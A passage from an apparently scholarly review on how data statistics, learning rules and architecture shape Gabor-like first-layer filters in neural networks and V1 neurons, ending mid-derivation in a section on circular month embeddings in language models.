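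Earlier researchers disagreed about how training on random labels affects a network's first layer. Bansal and colleagues thought the layer stayed close to its random starting point, which would make its similarity across networks trivial. Maennel and colleagues found that the covariance of the filters comes to share its eigenvectors with the covariance of the patches. The peaked profiles support Maennel and colleagues. But shared eigenvectors alone don't determine how sensitive the layer becomes to each component, and predicting that sensitivity requires a theory of the training process.

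### Why gradient descent produces a peak

Chowers and Weiss derived the profile for a much simpler network trained by gradient descent on the squared error. The network has one layer of linear filters, and its output is the average of their responses over all positions in the image.

1. Since the network only adds and averages, its output depends on the average filter $\bar w$ and the average patch of the image.
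2. Each training step moves the average filter according to $\bar w\leftarrow\bar w-\eta(A\bar w-b)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is the covariance of the average patches, and $b$ is the mean product of average patch and label.
3. Along each principal component this becomes a separate equation for one number. If $\lambda_i$ is the typical strength of component $i$ in the patches, each step closes a fraction $\eta\lambda_i^2$ of the remaining distance to the final value, which is $u_i^\top b/\lambda_i^2$.
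4. If the labels are unrelated to the components, $u_i^\top b$ would be zero with unlimited data. A finite dataset always contains accidental correlations, and their typical size is proportional to $\lambda_i$.

Together these steps give

$$e_i\ \propto\ \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

after $t$ training steps, apart from a remnant of the starting weights. The labels have dropped out. For three components of strength 10, 1 and 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.005, the formula gives these values:

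| Training steps | $\lambda=10$ (coarse) | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.1$ (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 9.93 |

After ten steps, only the coarse component has reached its final value, and the layer is most sensitive to it. After 1,000 steps, the middle component has overtaken it and the fine one has not yet reached its final value, so sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequency. After 100,000 steps, the values are close to $1/\lambda$, which is whitening.

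In Atick and Redlich's theory, receptor noise produces a similar peak. Here, fine detail is weak because training stopped before the network learned it. The peak lies where $\eta t\lambda^2\approx1.26$, so in images whose component strength falls as $1/f$, its frequency should grow with the square root of training time. Under this training-time explanation, agreement between networks depends partly on people training them for similar lengths of time at similar learning rates.

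The formula fits real networks well, even though they are nonlinear and use a different loss function. Its correlation with their profiles was 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with about 0.1 for random filters. Each fit used the best value of $t$, but adjusting one number can't make the formula match an arbitrary curve this closely.

The first layers of real networks also remove much of the correlation between distant points, as the theory predicts. The original colour values had a correlation above 0.5 at a distance of ten pixels, and random filters left it almost unchanged. The trained filters reduced it to about 0.2.

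The derivation is weaker than the fits. It assumes that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, but neighbouring patches of a photograph resemble each other. It also assumes that in a large dataset the accidental correlation for each component is close to its average size. However, the average and the spread shrink at the same rate as data accumulate, so the spread stays at about 76% of the average. A single set of labels should therefore give a noisy profile that follows the formula only on average. A network with many outputs probably smooths out this noise by combining many accidental correlations.

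Another limitation, more important for edge detectors, is that training adds the same pattern to every filter in the linear network. If the starting weights are small, the layer ends up with many near-copies of a single filter. That can be enough to match an energy profile, but AlexNet's 96 kernels clearly differ from each other, and this theory doesn't explain why.

### Changing one component at a time

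In one of two further experiments that altered the images or labels in a controlled way, Chowers and Weiss multiplied every CIFAR-10 patch by a constant factor along a single principal component, which strengthened that component without linking it to the labels. The profiles of trained networks shifted, and the formula matched the shift when its $\lambda_i$ were changed in the same way. This difference between datasets is not irrelevant in the renormalization-group sense, because it directly affects the first layer.

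In the other experiment, they made the labels depend on the statistics. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images by their energy in one component, divided them into ten equal groups and used the group number as the label. They repeated this for each of the 27 components. When the labels depended on the 15th component, the correlation between the true-label and random-label profiles fell to about zero. The correlation fell most for components that had little influence on networks trained with random labels.

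So the labels can affect what the first layer learns. Ordinary object categories happen to be nearly uncorrelated with the energy in any one component, as Chowers and Weiss confirmed for CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes. This experiment goes beyond their theorem, which concerns correlations between the labels and the component's value. The energy is the square of that value, which can be positive or negative. A linear network therefore could not have used these labels in the same way, but a nonlinear network could, and its first layer changed accordingly.

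Deeper layers also move away from a flat spectrum, but towards low frequencies. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) examined the 3 × 3 kernels in every layer of two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50. In the random starting weights, the energy was spread evenly. Training concentrated most of it in the constant component, which averages over the kernel, and in simple gradients, which compare its two sides. Most of these kernels act on feature maps, so the statistics of photographs can't explain them directly.

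### Photographs and noise that lead to the same sinusoids

More recently, Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, used a different objective and changed the images much more. Contrastive learning uses no labels. It trains a network to give nearly the same output when an image is cropped, blurred or recoloured (changes called augmentations), but different outputs for different images. They trained small networks on three collections of photographs and six kinds of artificial image, including fractal noise, which has a power-law spectrum but random phases, and "dead leaves", made of overlapping simple shapes. Each network had 256 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, a nonlinearity, an average over the whole image and a final linear layer.

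When the two versions of an image differed only in crop position, the filters on all nine datasets became sinusoids that filled their windows, with no Gaussian envelope. The type of filter did not visibly differ between photographs, which contain edges, and fractal noise, which does not.

The theory behind this result combines an old fact about images with an optimization problem. Each Fourier coefficient of an image is a weighted sum over all its pixels. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the central limit theorem applies under mild conditions, even though the pixels are correlated. The larger the image, the closer each coefficient comes to a Gaussian, and the closer any two coefficients come to being independent. The squared coefficients stay the same when the image shifts. For the simplest augmentations, a network can therefore minimize the loss, in a slightly modified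 form, with outputs

$$y_i=\frac{|\hat x(k_i)|^2}{g(k_i)},$$

where $\hat x(k_i)$ is the image's Fourier coefficient at frequency $k_i$ and $g(k_i)$ is its average power in the dataset. The division gives every output the same variance, which spreads the images out as evenly as the loss requires.

Any choice of frequencies is equally good in that case. If the augmentations also add noise, strong frequencies become better choices because the noise obscures them less. Torralba and Weiss calculate the compromise by dividing a fixed total sensitivity into small increments and assigning each to the frequency where it currently helps most. For natural images this favours intermediate frequencies, and the power spectrum determines which ones. Networks trained on noise also performed better on CIFAR-10 photographs when the noise had a similar spectrum.

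This derivation of first-layer filters comes closest to universality in the physicists' sense. Adding up many pixels makes the details of their distribution irrelevant, just as repeated addition shrinks skewness and kurtosis, so very different images provably lead to the same kind of filter. But that filter is a sinusoid. The details lost in the sum include the phase alignments that produce edges, and without them nothing favours a localized filter.

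Localized filters did appear when Torralba and Weiss switched to the augmentations that leading systems use (mirror images, crops of random size and shape, and nonlinear colour changes). They suggest that localized filters are more stable under these alterations, but did not derive this. The images were the same as before, so edges in the data are not enough to produce localized filters, and the training objective must also make those edges useful. The architecture probably contributes too, because averaging over the whole image discards the position of whatever a filter detected. Even photographs of centred faces, whose statistics do vary with position, gave sinusoids in these networks.

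### Removing the edges but keeping the covariance

One can test which statistics produce localized filters by keeping the second-order statistics fixed and removing all others. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) did this in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, using artificial images and a fully connected network, whose architecture doesn't favour neighbouring pixels.

They made each image from a smooth Gaussian random pattern $z$ by passing every pixel through an S-shaped function:

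$$x_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z(g)}\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{g\,z_{ij}}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The gain $g$ controls the sharpness and $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. At low gain the function is nearly a straight line and the image stays almost Gaussian. At high gain most pixels are close to one of two extremes, with sharp boundaries between light and dark regions. The network had to distinguish two classes of 28 × 28 images, one with correlations extending over about a tenth of the image's width and the other over about a fifth.

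A network with 100 hidden units got more than 98% of the images right. About half of its units developed localized receptive fields and detected the long-range class. The rest turned into combinations of a few high-frequency waves and detected the short-range class. Ingrosso and Goldt measured localization by the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

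It equals 1 if only one weight is nonzero, 0.1 if ten weights are equal and the others are zero, and about 0.001 if all 784 weights are equal. It rose during training for the localized units and stayed very small for the others.

For the control, they measured the covariance of the images after applying the S-shaped function, then drew Gaussian images with the same covariance. These images look blurred. The network, the task and the pairwise correlations were unchanged, and accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became localized. All of them learned mixtures of waves, and the participation ratio stayed near zero throughout training.

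This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two photograph collections, which differ in many ways at once. Removing higher-order structure changes the kind of feature the network learns, so that structure is not an irrelevant detail for this network.

Like convolutional filters, the localized fields had nearly the same shape and together covered the whole input in a one-dimensional version of the task with about three times as many hidden units as inputs. Ingrosso and Goldt then trained a convolutional network on the same data, with filters between 9 and 59 pixels wide. It learned filters that closely resembled the fields of the fully connected network. In this case, the learned filters changed with the dataset but stayed nearly the same across the two architectures, as expected if shared data are responsible for the similarity.

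### When the higher-order structure takes effect

In Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments, the network learned second-order statistics first. They compared the error of a network with eight hidden units and 400 inputs to the predictions of a theory that treats the inputs to each unit as Gaussian. The theory was accurate for roughly the first 40,000 training steps and failed at about the time the receptive fields began to localize. Until then, a network trained on the Gaussian control images did as well on the sharp-edged images as a network trained on the sharp-edged images themselves.

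They also reduced the problem to one unit, whose weights change approximately as

$$\dot w=\frac12\sum_{\mu}\left(c_2^\mu+c_4q^\mu\right)C^\mu w+\frac{c_4}{2}\sum_{\mu}\Delta T^\mu w^{\otimes3}.$$

The sums run over the two classes $\mu$. $C^\mu$ is the covariance of a class, $q^\mu=w^\top C^\mu w$, and the numbers $c_2^\mu$ and $c_4$ depend on the activation function and the target. $\Delta T^\mu$ is the fourth-order cumulant, which describes how four pixels vary together beyond what their pairwise correlations imply, and is zero for Gaussian images. The factor $w^{\otimes3}$ means that the cumulant acts on three copies of the weights. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the second sum, the unit never became localized, at any gain. When they kept it, the unit became more localized as the gain increased, and the width of its field followed the width of the dominant pattern in the cumulant.

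### An amplifier for large weights

A cumulant with four indices is hard to analyse, and Lufkin and colleagues replaced it with a function of a single variable. They studied one unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, on the same kind of task. Early in training its weights follow

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt}=\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_1w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w ,$$

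where $\tau$ is the learning rate and $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances of the short-range and long-range classes. Multiplying $w$ by $\Sigma_1$ averages the weights around each position. The function $\varphi$, which they call the amplifier, then acts on each of these local averages separately. For pixels $X$ from the long-range class,

$$\varphi(a)=\mathbb E\!\left[X\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt2}\,\frac{a}{\sqrt{1-a^2}}\right)\right].$$

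Close to zero, every distribution of pixel values with variance 1 gives the same straight line, $\varphi(a)\approx0.80\,a$. The distributions differ at larger $a$. Suppose that the local average is 0.8 in one place and 0.1 in another, a ratio of 8. The amplifier changes that ratio as follows:

| Pixel values | Excess kurtosis | $\varphi(0.1)$ | $\varphi(0.8)$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always +1 or −1 | −2 | 0.080 | 0.818 | 10.2 |
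| Gaussian | 0 | 0.080 | 0.638 | 8.0 |
| zero in 90% of cases, otherwise ±3.16 | 7 | 0.079 | 0.316 | 4.0 |

With two-valued pixels, a region that happens to have larger weights gets disproportionately large updates, until one region dominates. With Gaussian pixels, the ratio between regions' weights stays exactly the same, so no region gains an advantage. With mostly-zero pixels, weaker regions catch up and the weights spread out.

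Lufkin and colleagues confirmed this effect of kurtosis in simulations. In 26 of 28 runs on two-valued data, the equation also predicted the exact pixel where the simulated network's field peaked, but in the other two it was far off. This precision is surprising because the derivation assumes that no single weight dominates, which stops being true as the field becomes localized.

Networks with ten hidden units behaved similarly. When their output weights were fixed, they learned sharply localized fields on data with an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and low-frequency waves on data with an excess kurtosis of 3.28. When the output weights were also trained, some units learned waves even on data that favoured localization.

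The harder test was the prediction that localized fields would not form on elliptical distributions. In such data, one random factor scales the whole image, much as contrast does, and all the non-Gaussianity comes from that factor. Every weighted sum of pixels then has a distribution of the same shape, so a localized filter's output is no more non-Gaussian than a wave's. One of the three examples was a Student $t$ distribution for which every weighted sum has infinite kurtosis. The unit still learned a single smooth wave, so high kurtosis was not enough to produce a localized field. A sinusoid fitted to the wave had an error of just under 10%, compared with about 4% in the other two examples.

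### From localized fields to Gabor-like filters

Data statistics can thus shape a network's filters even when its objective has no term for efficient coding. The images' covariance and gradient descent are nearly sufficient to explain the energy profile, but localization also requires suitable higher-order structure in the images. Gabor-like filters are localized, oriented and band-pass, and none of these models explains all three properties.

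Lufkin and colleagues' receptive fields have no preferred orientation or phase. They are also not band-pass, because a localized bump of one sign responds to uniform brightness. Passing the inputs through centre-surround filters first gave fields with separate positive and negative parts. This resembles Bertoni and colleagues' network, which learns its centre-surround stage. For orientation, Lufkin and colleagues point to work by Karklin and Simoncelli that links it to noise in an efficient-coding model. If noise turns out to be necessary, the explanation for orientation would be closer to the older theories than the one for localization is.

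It's also unclear how well the artificial images represent photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks don't develop convolution-like filters on ordinary image classification unless researchers add something, such as pruning or a special penalty. In convolutional networks trained on photographs, though, the higher-order structure does begin to have an effect at a recognizable point in training. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt tracked the responses of first-layer filters while AlexNet, a DenseNet and a ResNet learned to classify ImageNet in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025). The responses were almost Gaussian at first, but their excess kurtosis rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. AlexNet's first recognizable Gabor filters formed during the same period.

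In the artificial task, the kurtosis moved in the opposite direction, falling below zero as the fields localized. The images can explain the difference. Pixels in the artificial images cluster at two extremes, so the responses of a unit with a small field do too. In a photograph, an edge filter responds strongly at the occasional edge and barely at all elsewhere. Both networks moved away from Gaussian responses, but an explanation that relies on two-valued pixels may not apply to photographs. In the amplifier equation, inputs that are mostly zero lead to waves.

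Higher-order structure also takes many examples to learn. Ricci and colleagues hid one non-Gaussian direction in otherwise Gaussian data with $d$ dimensions and asked how many examples an algorithm needs to find it. FastICA, the most popular algorithm for independent component analysis, needs about $d^4$. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, needs about $d^3$, and a version with a smoothed loss needs about $d^2$, the fewest possible for any efficient method. For 100 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 100 million, 1 million and 10,000 examples. On real ImageNet patches, FastICA succeeded with only $2d^2$ examples, which Ricci and colleagues attribute to the unusually strong non-Gaussian structure of photographs.

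*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) reports that the higher-order structure carried by Fourier phases is hard for networks to learn when the power spectrum is nearly flat. A power-law spectrum like that of natural images makes learning much faster, in theory and in simulations that included convolutional networks trained on textures, ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Although the covariance of photographs can't explain why networks learn edge filters in particular, it may determine whether they learn them in a reasonable time.

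To explain the first layer convincingly, researchers would need to train a network on artificial images with known statistics, using only an ordinary training objective, and get filters that are localized, oriented and band-pass. Ricci and colleagues call it an open challenge to find a model of images that produces such filters in this way.

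## Changed visual input and changed wiring in animals and networks

Experiments that change what a young animal sees, or which part of its brain receives signals from the eyes, show that visual input affects the orientations that cortical neurons prefer. But V1 neurons in many animals already prefer particular orientations before the eyes open, which is a problem for any theory in which these neurons learn their filters from natural images.

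### Kittens reared among stripes

The V1 neurons of a normal cat together cover all orientations. Blakemore and Cooper (1970), in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment*, tested whether this depends on what the cat sees early in life. They kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a cylinder painted with black and white stripes of one orientation. After almost 300 hours of stripes in the first five months, they found no neurons that responded to the perpendicular orientation, and almost all preferred an orientation within 45 degrees of the stripes. Hirsch and Spinelli had earlier reared kittens with vertical stripes in front of one eye and horizontal stripes in front of the other. Of 21 neurons with elongated receptive fields, 20 closely matched the orientation their eye had seen.

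Two processes could produce this bias. Under the instruction hypothesis, the input sets a neuron's filter, so neurons that started with other preferences shift towards the orientation of the stripes. Under the selection hypothesis, neurons keep their innate preferences regardless of the input, and those tuned to unseen orientations stop responding.

Blakemore and Cooper favoured instruction, and they found no silent stretches of cortex. *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* summarizes a different result from Stryker and colleagues, who later fitted cats with goggles that showed only parallel lines. Many neurons had become unselective or unresponsive, often in clusters. The selective neurons between the clusters still followed the orderly sequence of orientation preferences seen in normal cats, as if the neurons tuned to unseen orientations had dropped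 out.

Goggles control the input better than a striped wall does, because a kitten can rotate the stripes on its retina by tilting its head. *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* describes kittens that wore strong cylindrical lenses from about three weeks of age, so that mainly vertical patterns reached their eyes. Two weeks later, optical imaging of V1 showed that 69% of the surface preferred orientations within 22.5 degrees of vertical, a range that covers a quarter of all orientations. If that range had also occupied a quarter of the surface at the start, and no neuron had changed its preference, about 64% of the cortex would have had to fall silent to produce this bias. This favours instruction, but not decisively, because each point in the image averages over many neurons and its preference can change when some of them fall silent,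 even if none of them switches.

The effect of visual experience on neurons' selectivity for direction of motion seems to depend on age. Roy, Christie and colleagues (2018), in *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development*, reviewed evidence that neurons in carnivores need visual experience to become selective for direction, but that an individual animal's experience can do little to alter their tuning. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset*, showed unusual moving patterns to ferrets that had never seen anything. In the youngest ferrets, neurons became selective for those particular patterns. In ferrets 1 to 10 days more mature, several hours of the same patterns produced the normal increase in direction selectivity instead.

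Stripe rearing changes the input statistics without altering the eye or the cortex's inherited machinery. It clearly changes how many neurons prefer each orientation. But orientation is only one parameter of a Gabor function, so the result doesn't show whether the shape of the filters also depends on the input. A defender of the renormalization explanation would also expect a change, because stripes of a single orientation break the rotational symmetry of the input, and symmetry is one of the few properties that determine a universality class. The result therefore isn't evidence against that explanation.

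### Visual input to auditory cortex

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, left the visual input of ferrets unchanged but redirected it to a different part of the cortex. One day after birth, they cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex, and removed one of the retina's usual targets. Axons from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to primary auditory cortex (A1). Fibres from the thalamus had not yet entered the cortex at that age, so A1 received visual signals from the start.

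When the ferrets were adults, Sharma and colleagues compared 42 neurons in rewired A1 with 48 in the V1 of normal ferrets. The two groups did not differ significantly in orientation selectivity, and both fired at about 14 spikes per second on average. A1 in normal ferrets did not respond to the same kind of gratings. The wiring within A1 had changed too. A tracer injected at one site labelled about 12 separate patches of connected neurons in both V1 and rewired A1, but only about four in normal A1. The preferred orientations of neurons in rewired A1 formed a less orderly map than in V1.

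A selectivity index does not describe the shape of a receptive field. Earlier recordings from rewired ferrets had found both simple and complex cells in A1, though with larger receptive fields and weaker responses than cells in V1.

So orientation selectivity developed even in a different cortical area, but A1 and V1 are both neocortex, with similar layers and cell types and probably similar rules for adjusting synapses. The result therefore fits both the view that shared input makes the neurons alike and parallelism, the view that inherited machinery does. The input also differed somewhat, because most of the retinal signals relayed to A1 came from a different class of ganglion cell than those relayed to V1. The ferrets also grew up with normal sight, so the experiment can't separate the effect of natural scenes from that of activity before the eyes opened.

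Sharma and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment in which artificial stimulation of the optic nerve left V1 neurons poorly tuned but did not change the normal layout of their preferences. They caution that the stimulation began late in development and may have been too unspecific to disrupt that layout.

### Retinal waves as training images

Neurons that are tuned before birth or before the eyes open can't have learned their tuning from natural scenes. Many species have more neurons for horizontal and vertical edges than for oblique ones. This bias matches natural scenes, which contain more of those edges, but it may have another cause. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reports that in young ferrets the bias shrinks after the eyes open, and that it is larger in animals reared in the dark.

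A defender of efficient coding could reply that evolution did the learning and the genes store the result, or that the developing brain supplies its own training images. Before the eyes open, neurons in the retina fire in spontaneous bursts, which trigger activity in neighbouring neurons and spread across the retina as waves.

Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, tested whether such waves would be enough. They generated patterns with a percolation model, in which a fraction $p$ of the points on a grid can become active. Each of these points becomes active once at least $t$ points within a distance $r$ are active. The resulting active regions have irregular outlines and look much like recorded waves. Albert and colleagues ran independent component analysis on 16 × 16 pixel patches and obtained localized, oriented, band-pass filters.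 Images from a more realistic model of retinal waves gave similar filters, but noise with the same kind of power-law spectrum and no wavefronts gave none.

This experiment replaced photographs with images from a different source, and the filters remained Gabor-like. Efficient coding can explain this result, since a wavefront is an edge and the analysis responds to edges whatever their source. A theory based on photographs alone would not predict it.

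Percolation also provides a small test of the renormalization idea, because it has a critical point. Activity stays in limited clusters below a threshold value of $p$ and spreads over the whole image above it. At many such thresholds, the large-scale geometry of the clusters does not depend on the local rules. Albert and colleagues generated patterns at the threshold for several combinations of $p$ and $t$, including $p=0.15$ with $t=1$ and $p=0.83$ with $t=10$. The resulting filters differed visibly, as did the range of orientations each responded to, so the local rules still affected the filters at the critical point. This may be because a 16-pixel filter is not much larger than the neighbourhood over which activity spreads ($r=3$), whereas universality concerns much larger scales.

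Real retinal waves are not at this threshold, as Albert and colleagues acknowledge. Timing is a more serious difficulty, because in ferrets the waves hardly overlap with the period when V1 becomes active. Albert and colleagues therefore suggest that spontaneous activity in the thalamus or in V1 itself could provide the training input, but much less is known about those patterns. Their simulation shows that wave-like activity would be enough to train a learner that looks for independent components, but not that the cortex learns this way.

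The result may not depend on that objective. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* trained units on simulated waves to make their output change as slowly as possible over time, and the units came to resemble complex cells.

### Oriented cells from unstructured noise

In 1986 Ralph Linsker showed that a model can produce oriented cells from noise that contains no waves or edges. His network is a stack of layers in which each cell receives most of its connections from cells directly below it and fewer from cells further away. Cells in the bottom layer fire at random and independently of one another. The layers learn in turn by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends tend to be active together. On average, the weight $w_i$ of input $i$ follows

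$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=k_1+\sum_j\left(Q_{ij}+k_2\right)w_j ,$$

where $Q_{ij}$ is the covariance between inputs $i$ and $j$, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. Each weight has an upper and a lower limit.

1. In the second layer all weights grow to the upper limit, so each cell averages its inputs. Neighbouring cells share inputs and therefore become correlated. If two cells each average 100 independent inputs and have 50 of them in common, their correlation is 0.5.
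2. In the third layer, with suitable constants, these correlations lead to centre-surround cells.
3. Over the next three layers, the correlations change. Close neighbours stay positively correlated, and cells somewhat further apart become negatively correlated.
4. In the seventh layer, a round receptive field is no longer the most stable outcome. Cells develop a central stripe or two opposed lobes. The rule favours no orientation, so accidents in the starting weights decide which one each cell acquires.

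Linsker's model develops oriented filters without shared image statistics. Each cell connects only to a limited region of the layer below, and this wiring provides the localization that pairwise correlations alone cannot. The model is therefore a clear case of a shared architecture and learning rule producing a feature. It also shows how details can be irrelevant without an RG flow. The averaged learning rule contains only covariances, so it makes no difference whether activity in the bottom layer is Gaussian or random binary, provided the variance is the same.

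The outcome depends on the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, which the modeler has to choose suitably for each layer. Other values can give cells with purely excitatory connections, for instance. The model shows that orientation selectivity can arise before birth without structured input, but it can't show that the cortex develops this way.

Albert and colleagues also object that explanations based on pairwise correlations could require the cortex to use one learning strategy before the eyes open and another afterwards. This would follow if sparse coding or independent component analysis, which depend on higher-order structure, refines the filters after birth. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* likewise argues for a single strategy throughout. A single strategy would be simpler, but that is not strong evidence for it, since development often uses different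 mechanisms at different stages.

### A narrow optic nerve

The retina's output cells have round centre-surround receptive fields, while many V1 cells have oriented ones. Efficient-coding theories usually explain the difference by assuming that the two stages minimize different quantities, such as the number of synapses in the retina and the rate of firing in V1. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) got both kinds of receptive field from one network with one objective by changing the width of a single layer.

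They trained convolutional networks to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The first two layers represented the retina, and the later layers represented the visual cortex. Every layer had 32 channels, or feature maps, except the second retinal layer, where the number varied. With one channel, that layer outputs only one number per image pixel, and the first cortical layer then expands this output 32-fold. This imitates the optic nerve, which has far fewer fibres than V1 has neurons.

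| Channels in the retina's output | Second layer (end of retina) | Third layer (start of cortex) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (no bottleneck) | mostly oriented | no centre-surround units |
| 4, 2 or 1 | centre-surround | mostly oriented |

Lindsey and colleagues trained ten networks of each design, starting from different random weights. When they added a second narrow layer to represent the relay in the thalamus, both narrow layers became centre-surround and the oriented units moved one layer deeper. Many of the oriented units combined the outputs of centre-surround units lined up along an edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for V1. Bertoni and colleagues' network, which has a single learned filter in front, fits the same pattern.

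A channel repeats the same weights across the image, much as one type of retinal cell repeats across the eye, so a bottleneck limits the number of both cell types and cells. To separate these effects, Lindsey and colleagues gave every retinal unit its own weights while keeping the number of units small. The units still developed centre-surround receptive fields, and they formed two groups, one preferring light centres and the other dark, as real ganglion cells do.

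In an efficient-coding model by Karklin and Simoncelli, noise determines whether centre-surround units or edge detectors appear. Lindsey and colleagues added image noise and an activity penalty to their network without a bottleneck. Its units stayed oriented at every setting that still allowed the network to classify images. This shows that a narrow layer can produce centre-surround units where noise does not, but it doesn't refute the role of noise in the earlier model, because the two models differ in many ways.

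The images, labels and optimizer were the same throughout, so the architecture must have caused the change. The same two kinds of filter recurred at different depths, which fits poorly with the idea that each layer is one step of a universal flow. Position in the network mattered less than whether a layer compressed or expanded its input. The experiment can't show how much the filters depend on photographs, because every network was trained on the same ones. Training the same architectures on phase-scrambled images would help to show this.

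### Training on fractals and structured noise

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, replaced all the photographs with fractals. They drew each fractal by starting from one point and repeatedly applying a rule chosen at random from a small set. Each rule rotates, stretches or shifts the point, and every point visited becomes a dot on a black background. Each set of rules defines one category, so the rules provide the labels as well as the images. A ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 such categories and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 87.6% without the fractals and 96.8% after training on ImageNet.

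Kataoka and colleagues compared the first-layer filters of several networks by eye, without a measure such as the energy profile, and judged those trained on fractals to be plainly different from those trained on photographs. Freezing the fractal-trained first layer during fine-tuning reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.1 points, but this is weak evidence that the filters are good, because Chowers and Weiss found that even random first-layer filters do little harm in a deep network.

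The fractals in this experiment differ from photographs in colour, background, power spectrum and edges, and the categories are different as well. The result shows that first-layer filters depend on at least one of these differences, but not which ones. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) extends the method to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and adds colour to the fractals.

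In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) varied the statistics of synthetic images more systematically. They used contrastive learning to train a ResNet-50 on each collection of images, froze it, and measured how well a linear classifier could recognize 100 ImageNet categories from its outputs.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 86.1% |
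| Photographs of places | 76.0% |
| Four synthetic collections combined | 60.7% |
| Images from an untrained generator, adjusted to contain oriented structure | 58.7% |
| Noise with the spectrum, colours and sparse wavelet statistics of natural images | 56.0% |
| Fractals | 44.1% |
| Overlapping simple shapes ("dead leaves") | 38.3% |
| None (random weights) | 10.8% |

Networks can thus learn much of what they need to recognize objects without seeing a photograph. Accuracy correlated only weakly with the slope of the training images' spectrum, so matching the spectrum of photographs was not enough to predict success. The training images' resemblance to ImageNet images, measured in the features of another trained network, was a much better predictor (the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.85).

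These accuracies measure usable information, so two networks with quite different filters can have similar accuracies. Baradad and colleagues visualized the third and fifth layers of a smaller network and found varied, structured features even after training on noise. Networks trained on squares with only horizontal and vertical sides responded only to patterns aligned with those axes, which resembles the result from the striped cylinders.

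By contrast, Torralba and Weiss (2026) found the same kind of first-layer filter after training on photographs and on fractal noise. But unlike Kataoka and colleagues' drawings, their fractal noise has no sharp edges, and the training objective that produced the matching filters did not use edges.

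## Periodic features for numbers and months in language models

Data statistics can also explain some features outside vision. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Many language models place the twelve months in calendar order around a circle, and their embeddings of numbers contain components that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Two studies from 2026 trace these patterns to statistics of the training text. One of them also found that a simple classifier can read a number's last digit from the embeddings of some models but not others, even when the models have the same periods.

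### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, started with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together in a short stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate frequencies. The association between the two words is

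$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

Each entry of the matrix is zero for two words that occur independently and positive for two words that occur together more often than chance. Word2vec approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

In English Wikipedia, the association between two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. It makes the 12 × 12 block of the matrix for the months circulant, which means that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Suppose, for example, that the association is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every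 month of separation. The row for January is then

$$\left(1,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac18,\ \tfrac1{16},\ \tfrac1{32},\ \tfrac1{64},\ \tfrac1{32},\ \tfrac1{16},\ \tfrac18,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac12\right).$$

Number the months from 0 to 11 and write $c(d)$ for the association at an interval of $d$ months. Multiplying the matrix by the wave $v_j=\cos(2\pi j/12)$ gives

$$(Mv)_i=\sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi(i+d)}{12}=\left[\sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi d}{12}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12} .$$

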